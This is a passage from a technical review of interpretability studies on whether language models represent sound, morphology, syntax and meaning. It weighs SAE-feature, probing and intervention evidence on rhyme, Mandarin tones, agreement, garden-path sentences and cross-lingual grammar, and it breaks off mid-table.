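The three features are in layers 7 and 9, and each has a Feature Representation Confidence (FRC) of 100%, so it separated the test sentences from their controls perfectly. Jing and colleagues conclude that the model "contains accurate IPA-related knowledge". The IPA (International Phonetic Alphabet) has a symbol for each speech sound, so "ship" is written /ʃɪp/.

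Whether the conclusion holds depends on the test sentences, but Jing and colleagues print examples only for morphology, syntax and semantics, and the sentences they released with LinguaLens don't cover sounds either. Nearly every English sentence contains vowels and stressed syllables, so nobody could write 80 ordinary control sentences without them. The sentences for vowels and stress therefore almost certainly differed from their controls in something visible in the text, such as IPA symbols or the words "vowel" and "stress". The IPA marks stress with a small raised line before the syllable, as in /ˈmjuːzɪk/ for "music". A feature that responded only to that line would score 100% without containing any information about how "music" sounds.

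Ordinary sentences with and without sibilants exist, but a feature that responded to the letter "s" would distinguish them almost as well as one that responded to the sound. Comparing four sets of words would separate the two explanations: words with both a sibilant and an "s", words with only the sibilant ("ocean", "chef"), words with only the "s" ("island", "aisle"), and words with neither.

A feature for IPA vowel symbols would still reflect something the model had learned, which it could do without hearing speech. *IPA-CHILDES & G2P+* (2025) trained language models only to predict the next symbol in utterances written in phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another. It then probed the models for nine properties of sounds in 11 languages, and most probes did significantly better than chance. The property that separates consonants from vowels was recoverable in every language,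 presumably because the two kinds of sound occur in different positions. Results for other properties varied, with nearly all the probes succeeding in Mandarin but only two in Spanish. So "IPA-related knowledge" may be a fair description of what Jing and colleagues found, but a model could have it without knowing that "night" rhymes with "kite".

They ran no interventions on the sound features, which LinguaLens left out, so neither version shows that a sound feature affects what the model writes. One test would be to change such a feature and see whether the model's rhymes change. Other researchers have run similar tests without SAEs.

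### Rhyme in Llama models

Text models can rhyme, though not always well. *PhonologyBench* (2024) tested models on converting spelling to pronunciation, counting syllables, and finding rhymes for 300 words. Researchers checked the rhymes against an online dictionary that lists about 1,200 per word. According to Ji, Hu and Hu (2026), in *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models*, the models did much better than chance on these tasks but 17% to 45% worse than people.

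McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, looked for the source of this ability in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a much smaller relative of the model in the central study. They first trained a probe on the embeddings of single-token words, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer, to predict which of 44 English phonemes each word contains. The probe was right for about 96% of the words, compared with 42% for one trained on random embeddings. But English spelling reveals much of a word's pronunciation, so a probe that recovered only the letters would also do well, and the comparison with random embeddings doesn't rule this out.

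The probe also gave them a direction for each phoneme. They asked the model for words that rhyme with "leet", but changed the embedding of "leet" by subtracting the direction for its vowel and adding the direction for the vowel in "let". As they made the change larger, the model's predictions tended to switch to words with the new vowel. Rhymes with different spellings, such as "debt" and "sweat", would be the most convincing evidence that the direction represents a sound, since a direction for the letter "e" could also produce "bet" and "pet".

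Their next experiment is harder to explain by spelling. Attention in each layer consists of several heads, which copy information between tokens in parallel. McLaughlin and colleagues ran the model on pairs of prompts, one for a rhyme with "clean" (the top answer was "keen") and one for a rhyme with "track" ("back"). They then copied the output of one component at a time from one run into the other and measured how far the model's preference moved between the two answers. On a scale where 1 is a complete switch, a single head in layer 12 moved it by 0.48. The next most influential component moved it by 0.19, and the average was 0.002. When they converted this head's output directly into scores for tokens, the highest-scoring tokens had similar sounds, including some in other scripts, such as an Arabic "sh" for "plush" and a Hindi "een" for "clean". The Arabic and Hindi tokens share no letters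 with the English words, so the head probably carries information about sound.

Setting the outputs of this head and two similar ones to zero stopped the model from producing a rhyme in one token. It instead built words from pieces, such as "l" and "ush" for "plush", and these words didn't always rhyme. If any one of the three heads was left intact, the model rhymed as before. In this case, components do compensate for one another, which is how Jing and colleagues explained their weak ablation results.

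McLaughlin and colleagues also plotted the phoneme directions along the main axes of variation in the layer-12 head's output. Vowels made with the tongue at the front of the mouth mostly fell on one side and those made with it at the back on the other, roughly as in a phonetician's vowel chart, though several vowels were out of place.

Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, tried to rule out spelling as a cue. They collected 200 rhyming pairs whose last three letters differ, such as "night" and "kite", and 200 pairs that don't rhyme, and trained probes to tell them apart. One of their models was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of the model that Jing and colleagues studied. Probes were 72.5% accurate on its embeddings and 79.8% accurate on its activations a fifth of the way through the layers, compared with about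 50% on random numbers.

Much of this accuracy can't come from comparing the two words. The probe used only the last token, whose embedding doesn't depend on the first word, yet the probe still reached 72.5% on the embeddings. The second words of the rhyming pairs must therefore differ from those of the other pairs in some way that helps the probe, perhaps in length or spelling. Only the 7 points gained in later layers are clear evidence that the model represents whether the words rhyme.

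Liao and Shi then separated the letters with slashes, so that the model received "b/o/y" instead of "boy". A fifth of the way through the layers, accuracy rose to 85.1%, almost 13 points higher than with the second word's embedding in the original format. So the model seems to represent rhyme better when it can process the letters one by one. But when they asked models directly whether two words rhyme, adding slashes did not reliably improve the answers.

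### Pronunciation without spelling

Chinese characters mostly don't show their pronunciation, although some contain a part that hints at it, so Chinese is better than English for separating sound from spelling. A Mandarin syllable has a final, a tone (its pitch pattern) and usually an opening consonant called the initial. For example, *bǎi* has the initial "b", the final "ai" and the third tone.

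Ji and colleagues gave 17 models pairs of sentences, each stating that two characters have the same pronunciation. Only one sentence in each pair was true. When the characters in the false sentence differed in initial, final and tone, the base models of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family chose the true sentence 56% to 79% of the time. When they differed only in tone, the same models scored 51% to 56%, hardly better than guessing. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest model tested, scored 98.4% when all three differed and 72.7% when only tone did.

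Ji and colleagues trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B and tested them on held-out characters. Tone was easy to recover even from the embeddings, whereas initials and finals became much easier to recover in later layers. The model therefore has information about tone that it barely uses when comparing two characters. Ji and colleagues suggest that identifying one character's tone may be easier than comparing two.

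Steering gave results closer to the model's behavior. They calculated the average difference in activations between characters that differ in only one property, such as the initial, and added this direction while the model was choosing a character. At the best strength, characters with the new property were more probable than those with the old one by 0.52 for initials and 0.40 for finals, but by only 0.16 for tones. In six selected changes of initial, between 76% and 85% of the characters not used to calculate the direction became more probable, so the direction is unlikely to be just a list of particular characters.

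Ji and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a version trained partly on audio. Probes recovered pronunciation from it more accurately, but its initials and finals were harder to steer, and it still scored only 59% on pairs that differ only in tone. A feature with a perfect FRC for stress or vowels could likewise have little effect on what the model writes.

Some characters also have several pronunciations. For example, 长 is *zhǎng* in the word for "grow" and *cháng* in the name of the Yangtze river. About 95% of the time, the largest Qwen2.5 models rejected a pronunciation that the character never has, but every model was close to chance at choosing which of its real pronunciations is correct in a given word.

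### Past tense, plural and "-ist"

Morphology is visible in text, so perfect scores are less surprising there. In SAELing, the past-tense feature has an FRC of 100%, the plural-noun feature 99.4%, and the feature for the agentive suffix, as in "journalist", 96.9%.

Jing and colleagues scored the plural feature against both ungrammatical and grammatical singular sentences. A feature that responded to the verb "are" or to correct grammar in general would have scored lower, so this one is probably responding to the noun itself. It might still be tracking the ending "-s" rather than the plural. Irregular plurals such as "mice" and singular nouns such as "lens" would test this. Past-tense features need the same check with verbs such as "went". Even a feature that passed might have little influence on the output, since strengthening a past-tense feature in the intervention tests rarely increased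 the use of the past tense.

The agentive suffix scores lowest of the three. Jing and colleagues give an example of a false response, in which a feature has an activation of 0.968 on "journalist" and 0.197 on "newspaper". SAELing's cutoff is a fifth of the feature's maximum activation, so it excludes the response to "newspaper" only if the feature's activation on some other word was above 0.985.

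The feature might respond to "newspaper" for at least two other reasons. The word ends in "-er", as "teacher" does, and it is closely related in meaning to "journalist". "River" would test the first explanation and "headline" the second. The score of 96.9% is also for another feature in the same layer, layer 12, so it doesn't show how often the feature in the example responds to such words.

### Tokens that don't match word parts

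A tokenizer splits words according to how often strings of letters occur in its training text, regardless of the words' structure. "Musical" consists of "music" and the ending "-al", and its syllables are "mu", "si" and "cal". Liao and Shi give the example of a tokenizer that splits it into "mus" and "ical", which match neither its meaningful parts nor its syllables.

Tokenization affects what a feature for a suffix can detect. Jing and colleagues describe "journalist" as a single token, so the model receives one number for the whole word, which doesn't mark "-ist" separately. A feature active on this token must reflect something the model has learned that "journalist" shares with other words, either the suffix or the fact that they name people. In a rarer word, "ist" may be its own token, and a feature could respond to it without any information about the rest of the word. Researchers could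 tell which of these explains a high score by scoring the feature separately on single-token words and on words the tokenizer splits.

Liao and Shi measured the mismatch between tokens and syllables as the share of positions between letters where only one has a boundary. "Musical" has six such positions. The syllables have boundaries after "mu" and "musi", and the tokens have one after "mus", so they differ at three positions and the mismatch is 0.5. The researchers compared 1,000 words with no mismatch and 1,000 with a mismatch above 0.25. A fifth of the way through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes explained 94% of the variation in the number of syllables for the first group and 78% for the second.

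Tokenization probably does weaken what the model learns about pronunciation, but by less than the large gap in the syllable results suggests. In a word with no mismatch, the number of syllables equals the number of tokens, so the probe only has to recover the token count. In BERT, an older model whose embeddings include each token's position, a probe on the embeddings alone explained 99.9% of the variation for these words. Predicting the phonemes themselves is a fairer test because counting tokens doesn't help much. On that test, the gap in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was much smaller, at 39% against 35% in the best layer.

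### How many features a part of speech needs

Past tense and plural are narrow categories, with a few endings each. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) tests whether broader categories, such as noun and verb, also have their own SAE features. The study used an SAE with 131,072 features for layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the predecessor of the model in the central study. It ran the SAE on GUM, a collection of about 252,000 tokens of English from many genres, with a part-of-speech label for every word.

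For each of 17 parts of speech, they trained a probe on the SAE features to separate its words from all others. They ranked the features by their weight in the probe and counted how many top-ranked features it took for 95% of the words in that category to activate at least one. The numbers below are calculated from the percentages they report for layer 30.

| Part of speech | Examples | Features needed |
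|---|---|---|
| Coordinating conjunction | and, or | 4 |
| Determiner | the, a | 11 |
| Preposition | of, by | 16 |
| Noun | dog, table | 34 |
| Verb | walk, see | 52 |
| Proper noun | Alice, London | 60 |
| Adjective | loyal, cute | 81 |

No single feature covered a whole category. English has only a few coordinating conjunctions, so four features could represent one common word each, with none for the category as a whole. Bondielli and colleagues also interpret the number of features mainly as a measure of how varied a category's words are. For adjectives, even the highest-weighted feature did not stand out from the rest. A search like LinguaLens, which scores each feature separately, would probably find no good feature for adjectives, although the information is present.

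Together, the selected groups contain 498 different features, and 12% of these belong to more than one group. A classifier that used only these 498 features assigned the right part of speech to 87% of words, about as many as one that used all the features. Accuracy fell to 69% when the researchers replaced half of the 498 with random features, and to 24% when they replaced all of them. The number of selected features was similar at other depths, with 530 at layer 2 and 501 at layer 15.

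The groups also respond to words outside their categories, however. On text that Bondielli and colleagues had not used to select the features, a noun activated an average of about 2.8 of the 17 groups, so nearly two belonged to other parts of speech. In short constructed sentences such as "I see the dog", the right group was active 94% of the time, but only 19% of all group activations were correct. Some of the errors came from features that respond to the first token of a text. In "I see the dog" these looked like pronoun features, but when the researchers put "1." at the start, the features activated on the number instead of "I".

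Part of this success may come from knowing each word's usual category rather than from using the sentence around it. As a control, Bondielli and colleagues gave every word a random part of speech and trained the probe again. It reached 54%, against 88% with the real labels, and they conclude that the identity of the word plays a minor role. But a probe on the embeddings, which contain no information about the sentence, also reached 88%. The control rules out a probe that memorizes a label for every word, but not one that relies on a word's usual part of speech, which its embedding can indicate. To show that the SAE features track grammar in context, the researchers would need to score them separately on words such as "drink", which is a verb in "to drink" and a noun in "the drink". A probe on the original layer-30 activations reached 92%, so the SAE lost some of the information.

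Another problem is that the tokenizer splits some words into pieces. For these words, Bondielli and colleagues used the activation of the first piece, reasoning that averaging the pieces might dilute the signal. But when Llama processes "ling", it has not yet received the rest of "linguistics", and English usually marks a word's category at the end. Using the last piece might well give better results for long and rare words.

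Bondielli and colleagues caution that probe weights are not causal evidence. Their probes also favor solutions with few features, so a feature the model relies on can get a weight of zero. They ran no interventions, so their study doesn't show how ablating all 11 determiner features at once would affect the model's sentences.

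## Syntax: agreement, sentence structure and violations

*Sparse Auto-Encoder Interprets Linguistic Features in Large Language Models* (Jing, Yao et al., 2025), which introduced SAELing, reports SAE features for five syntactic phenomena in Llama-3.1-8B. Each feature separates sentences with its phenomenon from control sentences almost perfectly.

| Phenomenon | Example | Layer | PS | PN | FRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
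| Intransitive verb | "She traveled to the supermarket." | 17 | 92.5 | 97.5 | 94.9 |
| Transitive verb | "She drove the car to the supermarket." | 17 | 100 | 90 | 94.7 |
| Linking verb | "The soup is cold." | 18 | 90 | 95 | 92.4 |
| Inversion | "Never have I seen such a storm." | 21 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Genitive | "The roof of the house was damaged." | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The genitive is the only one of the five with minimal contrast pairs. For the other four, deleting the verb would leave an incomplete statement, so Jing and colleagues scored those features only against grammatical counterfactual sentences. The genitive feature also has the best evidence, because it was inactive on sentences that use "of" in another role. A further test would be whether it activates on "the house's roof", which expresses the same relation without "of".

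The features for transitive and intransitive verbs probably reflect vocabulary more than sentence structure. The intransitive feature is much more active on "traveled" than on "drove" in the two sentences above. At that point the model has received only "She" and the verb, so the difference can't come from the object, which appears later. In "She drove to the supermarket", where "drove" has no object, the feature's activation on "drove" would be exactly the same. Linguists record which verbs take an object, so this is still grammatical information, but it is about the verb rather than the sentence. A feature for the structure of these sentences would have to be active after the verb.

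Of the five, Jing and colleagues ran interventions only on the linking-verb feature, and its Feature Intervention Confidence (FIC) was modest.

### Following number from noun to verb

Agreement is a better test of structure because a verb's form depends on a noun that can be many words back. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, by Jacob Solinsky and Serguei Pakhomov, traces this dependency in Pythia-70M, an openly available model with only six layers. Solinsky and Pakhomov then checked their main finding in Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

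They trained SAEs on what each attention and MLP layer of Pythia adds to the residual stream, on the embeddings, and on the output weights, which turn the last activation into scores for the next token. In their notation, 4:mlp:961 is feature 961 of the MLP in layer 4, counting layers from 0.

To measure agreement, they needed a single number for how strongly a model prefers singular verbs at a given point. Comparing "is" with "are" would be too narrow, because a feature involved in forms like "is walking" could affect that pair without having anything to do with number. They therefore used 367 verbs whose singular and plural forms are each a single token, leaving out words like "houses" that are often nouns. Each verb gets a score:

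score = ln(P(singular form) / P(plural form))

The logarithm keeps "is/are", "has/have" and "does/do" from drowning out the other verbs. But the scores of improbable verbs are noisy. After "The dogs that the cat sees", Pythia gives the incorrect "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and the correct "shoot" only 0.00005. Solinsky and Pakhomov reduced this noise by weighting each verb according to how probable it is in either form:

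weight = −1 / ln(P(singular form) + P(plural form))

A verb whose two forms have a combined probability of 10% gets a weight of 0.43, while "shoots/shoot" gets 0.11. The measure also penalizes edits that raise or lower the probability of both forms of a verb, or that change the overall probability of verbs, since an edit to number should affect only the choice of form.

To find candidate features, they used Cliff's delta to compare each feature's activation on singular and plural prompts. Cliff's delta is the chance that a random plural prompt has a higher activation than a random singular one, minus the chance of the reverse. They kept features with a delta above 0.7 or below −0.7. If there are no ties, this means that one group has the higher activation in more than 85% of comparisons.

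Then they swapped values. They ran the model on "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park" and recorded a feature's value on the noun in each. They ran the plural prompt again with the feature set to its value from the singular prompt, and did the reverse for the singular prompt. The strength of the feature is the share of the gap between the two prompts that the swap closes:

strength = (score after swap − original score) / (score of other prompt − original score)

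If the model's score is +2 for the singular prompt and −2 for the plural one, and the swap moves the plural prompt's score to 0, the strength is 0.5. The central study uses a fixed value of 10, whereas a swap uses only values that the feature takes on such sentences.

### Plural as the marked form

The table gives the strength of the most influential plural feature in each model's embeddings. In each cell, the first number is for making a plural prompt singular, and the second is for making a singular prompt plural. The next verb agrees with "man" after "The man that the dog sees", but with "dog" after "The man that the dog".

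| Model | "The man in the park" | "The man that the dog sees" | "The man that the dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.47 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.26 | 1.10 / 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.96 |

These are large effects for one feature on one word. In Llama, changing the feature's activation on "dog" has almost the same effect on the verb as replacing the word with "dogs".

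Across the three models, 15 embedding features had a strength of about 0.2 or more on at least one of these sentence types. Fourteen were higher on plural nouns and one, in Llama, was higher on singular nouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that plural is the marked form in these models and singular is mostly the absence of the mark. English works this way too, since "dogs" has an ending and "dog" has none. In Pythia, the exception was a set of longer sentences, such as "The birds that he's out in the woods looking for", where they found some features for singular nouns.

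An SAE might produce part of this asymmetry by itself. Its decoder adds the same offsets to every activation, so if most nouns in the training text are singular, the offsets can represent singular number by default. The SAE could then mark only plurals, and use one fewer of its few active features on singular nouns. But the model's errors, which don't depend on any SAE, show a similar asymmetry. Pythia has more trouble choosing the verb after "The lawyers that the minister" than after "The lawyer that the ministers", so a plural noun that the verb shouldn't agree with interferes more than a singular one. Psychologists have found a comparable asymmetry in people.

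In the table, the finding that plural is marked holds for all three models, but the finding that the mark is easier to remove than to add holds only for Pythia and Gemma. In Llama, adding it usually has a stronger effect than removing it.

Pythia has several plural features. One of the main ones is most active on words for people ("children", "farmers"), another on objects ("lamps", "trucks"), and a third on words to do with art, religion and learning ("poems", "saints"). A search that scores features one at a time, as in LinguaLens, would underrate each of them. The larger models had fewer plural features, and one feature dominated across all three sentence types.

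The effects of the eight features in Pythia must also overlap. On sentences like "The man that the dog sees", their separate strengths for making a plural prompt singular add up to 3.6 times the whole gap. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their SAEs sometimes split what should be one feature into several.

### Routes to the verb, and a misleading feature

When the subject comes right before the verb, as in "The man that the dog", its number is already at the last token, where the model predicts the verb. Otherwise, attention has to move it there. In Pythia, it moves either directly from the noun to the last token or through the token just after the noun.

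The two-step route relies on 4:attn:429, a feature that promotes plural verbs. When the main subject is plural, this feature is active on every token of the clause that follows, even where the next word should not be a verb. This causes errors when the clause has a singular subject of its own. After "The boys that the mother", the next verb should be singular, but 4:attn:429 promotes a plural one. Setting it to zero on the last token shifted the model's predictions towards singular verbs, which is good evidence that the feature contributes to this well-known kind of mistake.

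The most important mechanism at the output is a feature that favours singular verbs by default. A plural noun mainly suppresses that feature and, to a lesser extent, promotes plural verbs directly.

Solinsky and Pakhomov also found a feature, 4:mlp:961, that can produce plural verbs but that Pythia doesn't use for agreement across clauses like the one in "The men that the dog sees". When they forced the feature to a high value on the last token of such prompts, the model strongly and consistently favoured plural verbs. Without intervention, the feature's value depended on whether "dog", the noun inside the clause, was singular or plural, but the next verb has to agree with "men".

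The same mistake is possible with enhancement in the central study. Solinsky and Pakhomov guard against it by requiring that a feature also take clearly different values on singular and plural prompts in ordinary use. Jing and colleagues check that their features respond to the phenomenon in the input, but they don't check whether a feature is active when the model is about to produce that phenomenon.

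The study also suggests caution with gradients, which Guo and colleagues found useful for predicting the effects of single features. In Gemma and Llama, a gradient-based filter missed important number features in the embeddings, so Solinsky and Pakhomov had to test every embedding feature directly (16,384 in Gemma and 32,768 in Llama).

### Sentences with two readings

Number has only two values, and the model can often get it from the form of one noun. Temporary ambiguity is harder, because the same words allow different structures. If a comma follows "After the politician signed the bill", the bill is what the politician signed, but if "was" follows, the bill is the subject of a new clause. Psychologists use the term "garden-path sentences" for sentences that first suggest the wrong structure.

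Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, collected 72 garden path sentences and studied how Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B process them. They first confirmed that the models respond to structure. Replacing "signed" with "rejected", which needs an object, made a comma more probable as the next token. Replacing it with "arrived", which can't have an object, made "was" more probable.

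They then estimated how much each SAE feature in Pythia influenced the choice between the two continuations. This gave 65 features for sentences like the one about the politician and 155 for sentences like "The guitarist knew the song". Most of the early-layer features respond to one word, such as "the". Later layers have features for subjects, objects and the ends of subordinate clauses. Hanna and Mueller interpreted all of these by hand because they found that language models described syntactic features poorly. This is a reason to treat GPT-4o's judgments about syntax in LinguaLens with some caution, although GPT-4o's task was easier.

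The researchers set the subject detectors to 2.0 and the object detectors to 0 on "bill", and changed the end-of-clause detectors so that the clause seemed to end at "signed". Pythia then gave "was" a higher probability than the comma. The opposite changes reversed which continuation was more likely in the guitarist sentences, and changing the same number of random features had no effect in either case. Here SAE features for abstract grammatical roles do control what the model writes next, at least when researchers change several of them together.

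The selected features are only part of the mechanism. Hanna and Mueller kept only these features and measured how much of the model's preference remained, on a scale where 1 means the preference is unchanged. The 155 features scored 0.20, so they preserved only a fifth of the preference. The 65 features scored 3.48, so they exaggerated it, and the features left out must normally counteract them. Getting close to 1 would have taken many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than 1,000 in Gemma.

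Pythia also tends to represent both readings of an ambiguous sentence at once. Features for both readings were active more than half the time, and a probe trained to recover sentence structure gave some probability to each.

Their last experiment is the most relevant to whether a model knows about structure in a wider sense. They gave Gemma complete sentences such as "The boy fed the chicken smiled" and asked questions such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" (The correct answer is no, because someone fed the chicken to the boy.) Gemma answered 83% of the questions correctly for one sentence type and 71% for the other. But the features behind its answers overlapped with those that had guided its predictions by only 0% and 0.2% for the two types. Changing the subject and object detectors hardly affected the answers. Many of the influential features promoted "Yes" and were active on phrases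 like "Of course". So Gemma has features for the structure of a sentence and uses them to predict the next word, but it makes little use of them when answering questions about that structure.

SAEs may be a poor tool for ambiguous sentences. *Priors in Time* (2025) compared 50 garden-path sentences, such as "The old man the boat", with controls such as "The sailors man the boat". In both, "man" is the verb, so the relation between the verb and its subject should look similar inside the model. This relation differed sharply between the two sets in standard SAE features, but stayed almost the same in one part of a different kind of autoencoder, which separates new information from what earlier tokens predict. A standard SAE processes each activation separately, which may hide structure that builds up over a sentence.

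### Filler-gap constructions without an SAE

In "I know who the man liked", the verb "liked" has no object after it because "who" fills that role. Linguists call this a filler-gap construction, which also occurs in relative clauses and in sentences like "The bagel, I liked". In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) asked whether models handle seven such constructions in the same way. They searched directly for one direction in the activations that controls the outcome, rather than training an SAE.

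They start from a pair such as "I know who the man liked", where a full stop can come next, and "I know that the man liked", where an object such as "him" has to follow. Let s be the activation from the sentence with "who", b the activation at the same place in the sentence with "that", and a a direction of length 1. The intervention gives b the same amount of a that s has and leaves everything else alone:

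new activation = b + (s·a − b·a) a

If s has 3 units of this direction and b has −1, the intervention adds 4 units to b. The researchers train a, keeping the model fixed, until the model predicts the full stop for the edited sentence with "that".

A direction trained to have an effect on one construction will usually have it there, so the important test is whether the effect transfers to other constructions. Boguraev and colleagues trained directions on some constructions and tested them on others in three Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. In single-clause sentences, the directions worked significantly better on the new filler-gap constructions than on two controls at every position tested. One control was subject-verb agreement, which spans a similar distance but involves no gap. The other was a choice between transitive and intransitive verbs, where the next token is similar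 but the structure differs.

The sharing is only partial. Directions transferred less well to embedded questions and relative clauses, and they transferred better when both fillers were people or both were things. Transfer also didn't seem to extend from sentences with one clause to sentences where the gap is a clause further away, though a purely abstract rule should cover both. According to *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), which reviews the study, directions from frequent constructions such as questions transferred widely, while rarer constructions such as "The bagel, I liked" mostly received transfer from the others.

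This method can show that different constructions depend on the same part of an activation, which a search for one feature per phenomenon doesn't test. But it requires researchers to decide in advance what to look for, while an SAE can in principle reveal a category nobody thought of.

### Grammatical concepts across languages

The main feature for plural verbs in Pythia's output weights also promotes "são", "sont" and "hanno", which are plural verb forms in Portuguese, French and Italian. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked systematically for features shared across languages in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, a model built to support 23 languages.

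For each language and each grammatical concept, such as plural or past tense, they trained a probe on activations from the middle layer. They then identified the 32 SAE features with the most influence on each probe and compared the lists across languages. Up to half of the features were the same. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender.

The overlap between different concepts is a fairer baseline than the overlap between random lists of 32 features, which would be close to zero, because different concepts could share features that are merely active on a lot of text. The overlap between concepts averaged 13.9%, though some pairs shared much more, such as singular and masculine at 40.6%. Many languages express both in one word, as in French "il", so even a good feature for one would often be active with the other.

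When Brinkmann and colleagues then ablated all the features shared between languages, probe accuracy in Llama fell to 61% on average. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter lowered it to 64%, so a small set of features carries most of the information that the probes use. As with any probe, this doesn't show that the language model uses the same information. Their translation tests are better evidence that it does, since they report that changing these features changed the grammar of the output with few side effects.

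A method with different weaknesses from those of SAEs also provides evidence that models share grammatical information across languages. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, applied the trained-direction method to 15 languages and four models, two of them small Llama models. Directions learned in one language also worked in others for number agreement, pronoun gender and filler-gap sentences. They transferred better between languages with more similar syntax. The researchers avoided SAEs, which find interpretable features even in untrained models and find different features from one training run to the next.

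### The search for an error detector

Hardy and Padó asked whether models have features that respond to grammatical errors, as well as features for the forms and constructions present in a sentence. They start from a theory in which the probability of a sentence depends on the message it expresses and on whether it is grammatical. The two sentences of a BLiMP pair express much the same message, so a feature that is active only on the unacceptable one could represent its ungrammaticality.

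Hardy and Padó tested GPT-2 small, three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with SAEs at four depths in each model. The models preferred the acceptable sentence in 74% to 80% of pairs. Hardy and Padó ranked the SAE features by how much more active they were, averaged over all tokens, on unacceptable sentences than on acceptable ones. They then ablated the top features together (15 in GPT-2) and measured the change in each sentence's log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities. As a control, they ablated the same number of other features chosen at random.

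An error detector should meet three conditions. With six models and 13 groups of phenomena, each condition can be met up to 78 times. The counts below are totals across the six models and include only statistically significant results.

| Condition | What ablating the candidates should do | Times met, out of 78 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Make unacceptable sentences more probable, by more than the random control does | 59 |
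| Stability | Leave acceptable sentences nearly unchanged, as the random control does | 12 |
| Preference | Affect unacceptable sentences more than acceptable ones, compared with the random control | 15 |
| All of these in the same layer | | 1 |

Without the significance test, the combined count rises only to 4. The one significant success, in GPT-2, is uncertain because Hardy and Padó also list GPT-2's results for each phenomenon at the layer that met the most conditions, and none of those results meets all three.

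The preference count probably understates how selective the features are. In words, the condition requires a larger effect on unacceptable sentences than on acceptable ones. But the published formula compares the log-likelihoods of the two sentences after ablation, not the changes in them. A phenomenon can therefore fail because the model clearly preferred the acceptable sentence to begin with. These are some of the GPT-2 results, as changes in log-likelihood:

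| Phenomenon | Unacceptable sentences | Acceptable sentences | Preference, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler-gap dependencies | +0.59 | +0.20 | met |
| Quantifiers | +0.44 | +0.13 | met |
| Determiner-noun agreement ("these books") | +0.19 | +0.05 | not met |
| Subject-verb agreement | +0.26 | +0.23 | not met |
| Island effects (limits on where a gap can be) | −0.80 | −0.73 | met |

A change of +0.59 makes a sentence about 1.8 times as probable, and +0.20 about 1.2 times. For determiner-noun agreement, ablation raised the probability of the unacceptable sentences more than that of the acceptable ones, as it should, but the result counts as a failure. Island effects count as a success even though ablation lowered the probability of the unacceptable sentences more. Judging by the changes alone, ablation favoured the unacceptable sentence in 12 of the 13 phenomena, though sometimes only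 slightly.

The negative conclusion still stands because of the stability condition. In the GPT-2 results, ablation changed the acceptable sentences by more than the allowed 0.05 for 10 of the 13 phenomena. The condition also requires that the change not differ significantly from the control's. This is strict when there are many sentences, and irregular word forms failed it with a change of only 0.016 against the control's 0.029, but most failures involved much larger changes. Ablating only the highest-ranked feature didn't solve the problem either.

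Hardy and Padó offer three possible reasons for their result. Their ranking may have missed the right features. The SAEs may not have isolated them, because a specific feature can take over some of the cases that a general one should cover. Or the information may be spread over several layers, in which case ablating one layer at a time would not remove it.

The ranking is a plausible cause. Like the summed activation that Jing and colleagues rejected, it can favour features that respond weakly throughout a sentence over features that respond strongly to the error. This could easily be checked by ranking features by the number of pairs in which they activate at the error.

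### Why a violation may need no feature

A language model may also have no error detector, because it can avoid errors without one. When Pythia processes "The dogs in the park", the plural noun lowers the probability of singular verbs before any verb appears. Suppose "are" then has a probability of 0.30 and "is" has 0.01. The sentence with "is" is 30 times less probable up to and including the verb, even if no feature responds to the mistake.

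A language model sets the probability of each token while it processes the previous one. In the BLiMP pair "Many girls insulted themselves/herself", the model has already set the probability of "herself" when it receives that word. A feature that activates on "herself" can affect only the prediction of what follows, which here is a full stop. An error detector that activates on the wrong word therefore can't be the reason that the model gave that word a low probability.

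A feature for errors could still help to predict later text. Someone who has made one grammatical mistake is more likely to make another, and a garbled sentence often comes from a garbled document. But such a feature would track the general quality of a text and would be somewhat active on clumsy sentences that break no rule. Hardy and Padó's candidates look more like this than like detectors of particular violations.

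## Semantics and pragmatics, and how the levels spread over layers and languages

Much of meaning isn't visibly marked in a text the way plurals and agreement are, so an SAE feature for causality or politeness would be better evidence that a model represents more than word forms. In SAELing, Jing and colleagues selected features for five semantic phenomena (causality, adversativity, progression, simile and metaphor) and two pragmatic ones (discourse markers and politeness). Adversativity is a contrast between clauses, as in "It was late, but she kept working". In a progression, one clause goes further than the one before, as in "He not only apologized but also paid for the damage". Discourse markers are words like "well" and "anyway" that organize a conversation.

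The causality feature has a Feature Representation Confidence (FRC) of 100%, the politeness feature about 98% and the simile feature about 92%. The metaphor feature has the lowest score of the seven, at 81.6%. Jing and colleagues read this as a sign that the model processes metaphor in a more complex way.

### Meaning or cue word

Most of these phenomena have a typical word. In the minimal contrast pairs for causality and the other relations between clauses, Jing and colleagues only deleted or changed the connective, so these pairs have the same cue-word problem as the simile pairs. Sentences like these would separate the word from the phenomenon:

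| Phenomenon | Cue word without the phenomenon | Phenomenon without the cue word |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | The word "because" has seven letters. | The river rose and flooded the road. |
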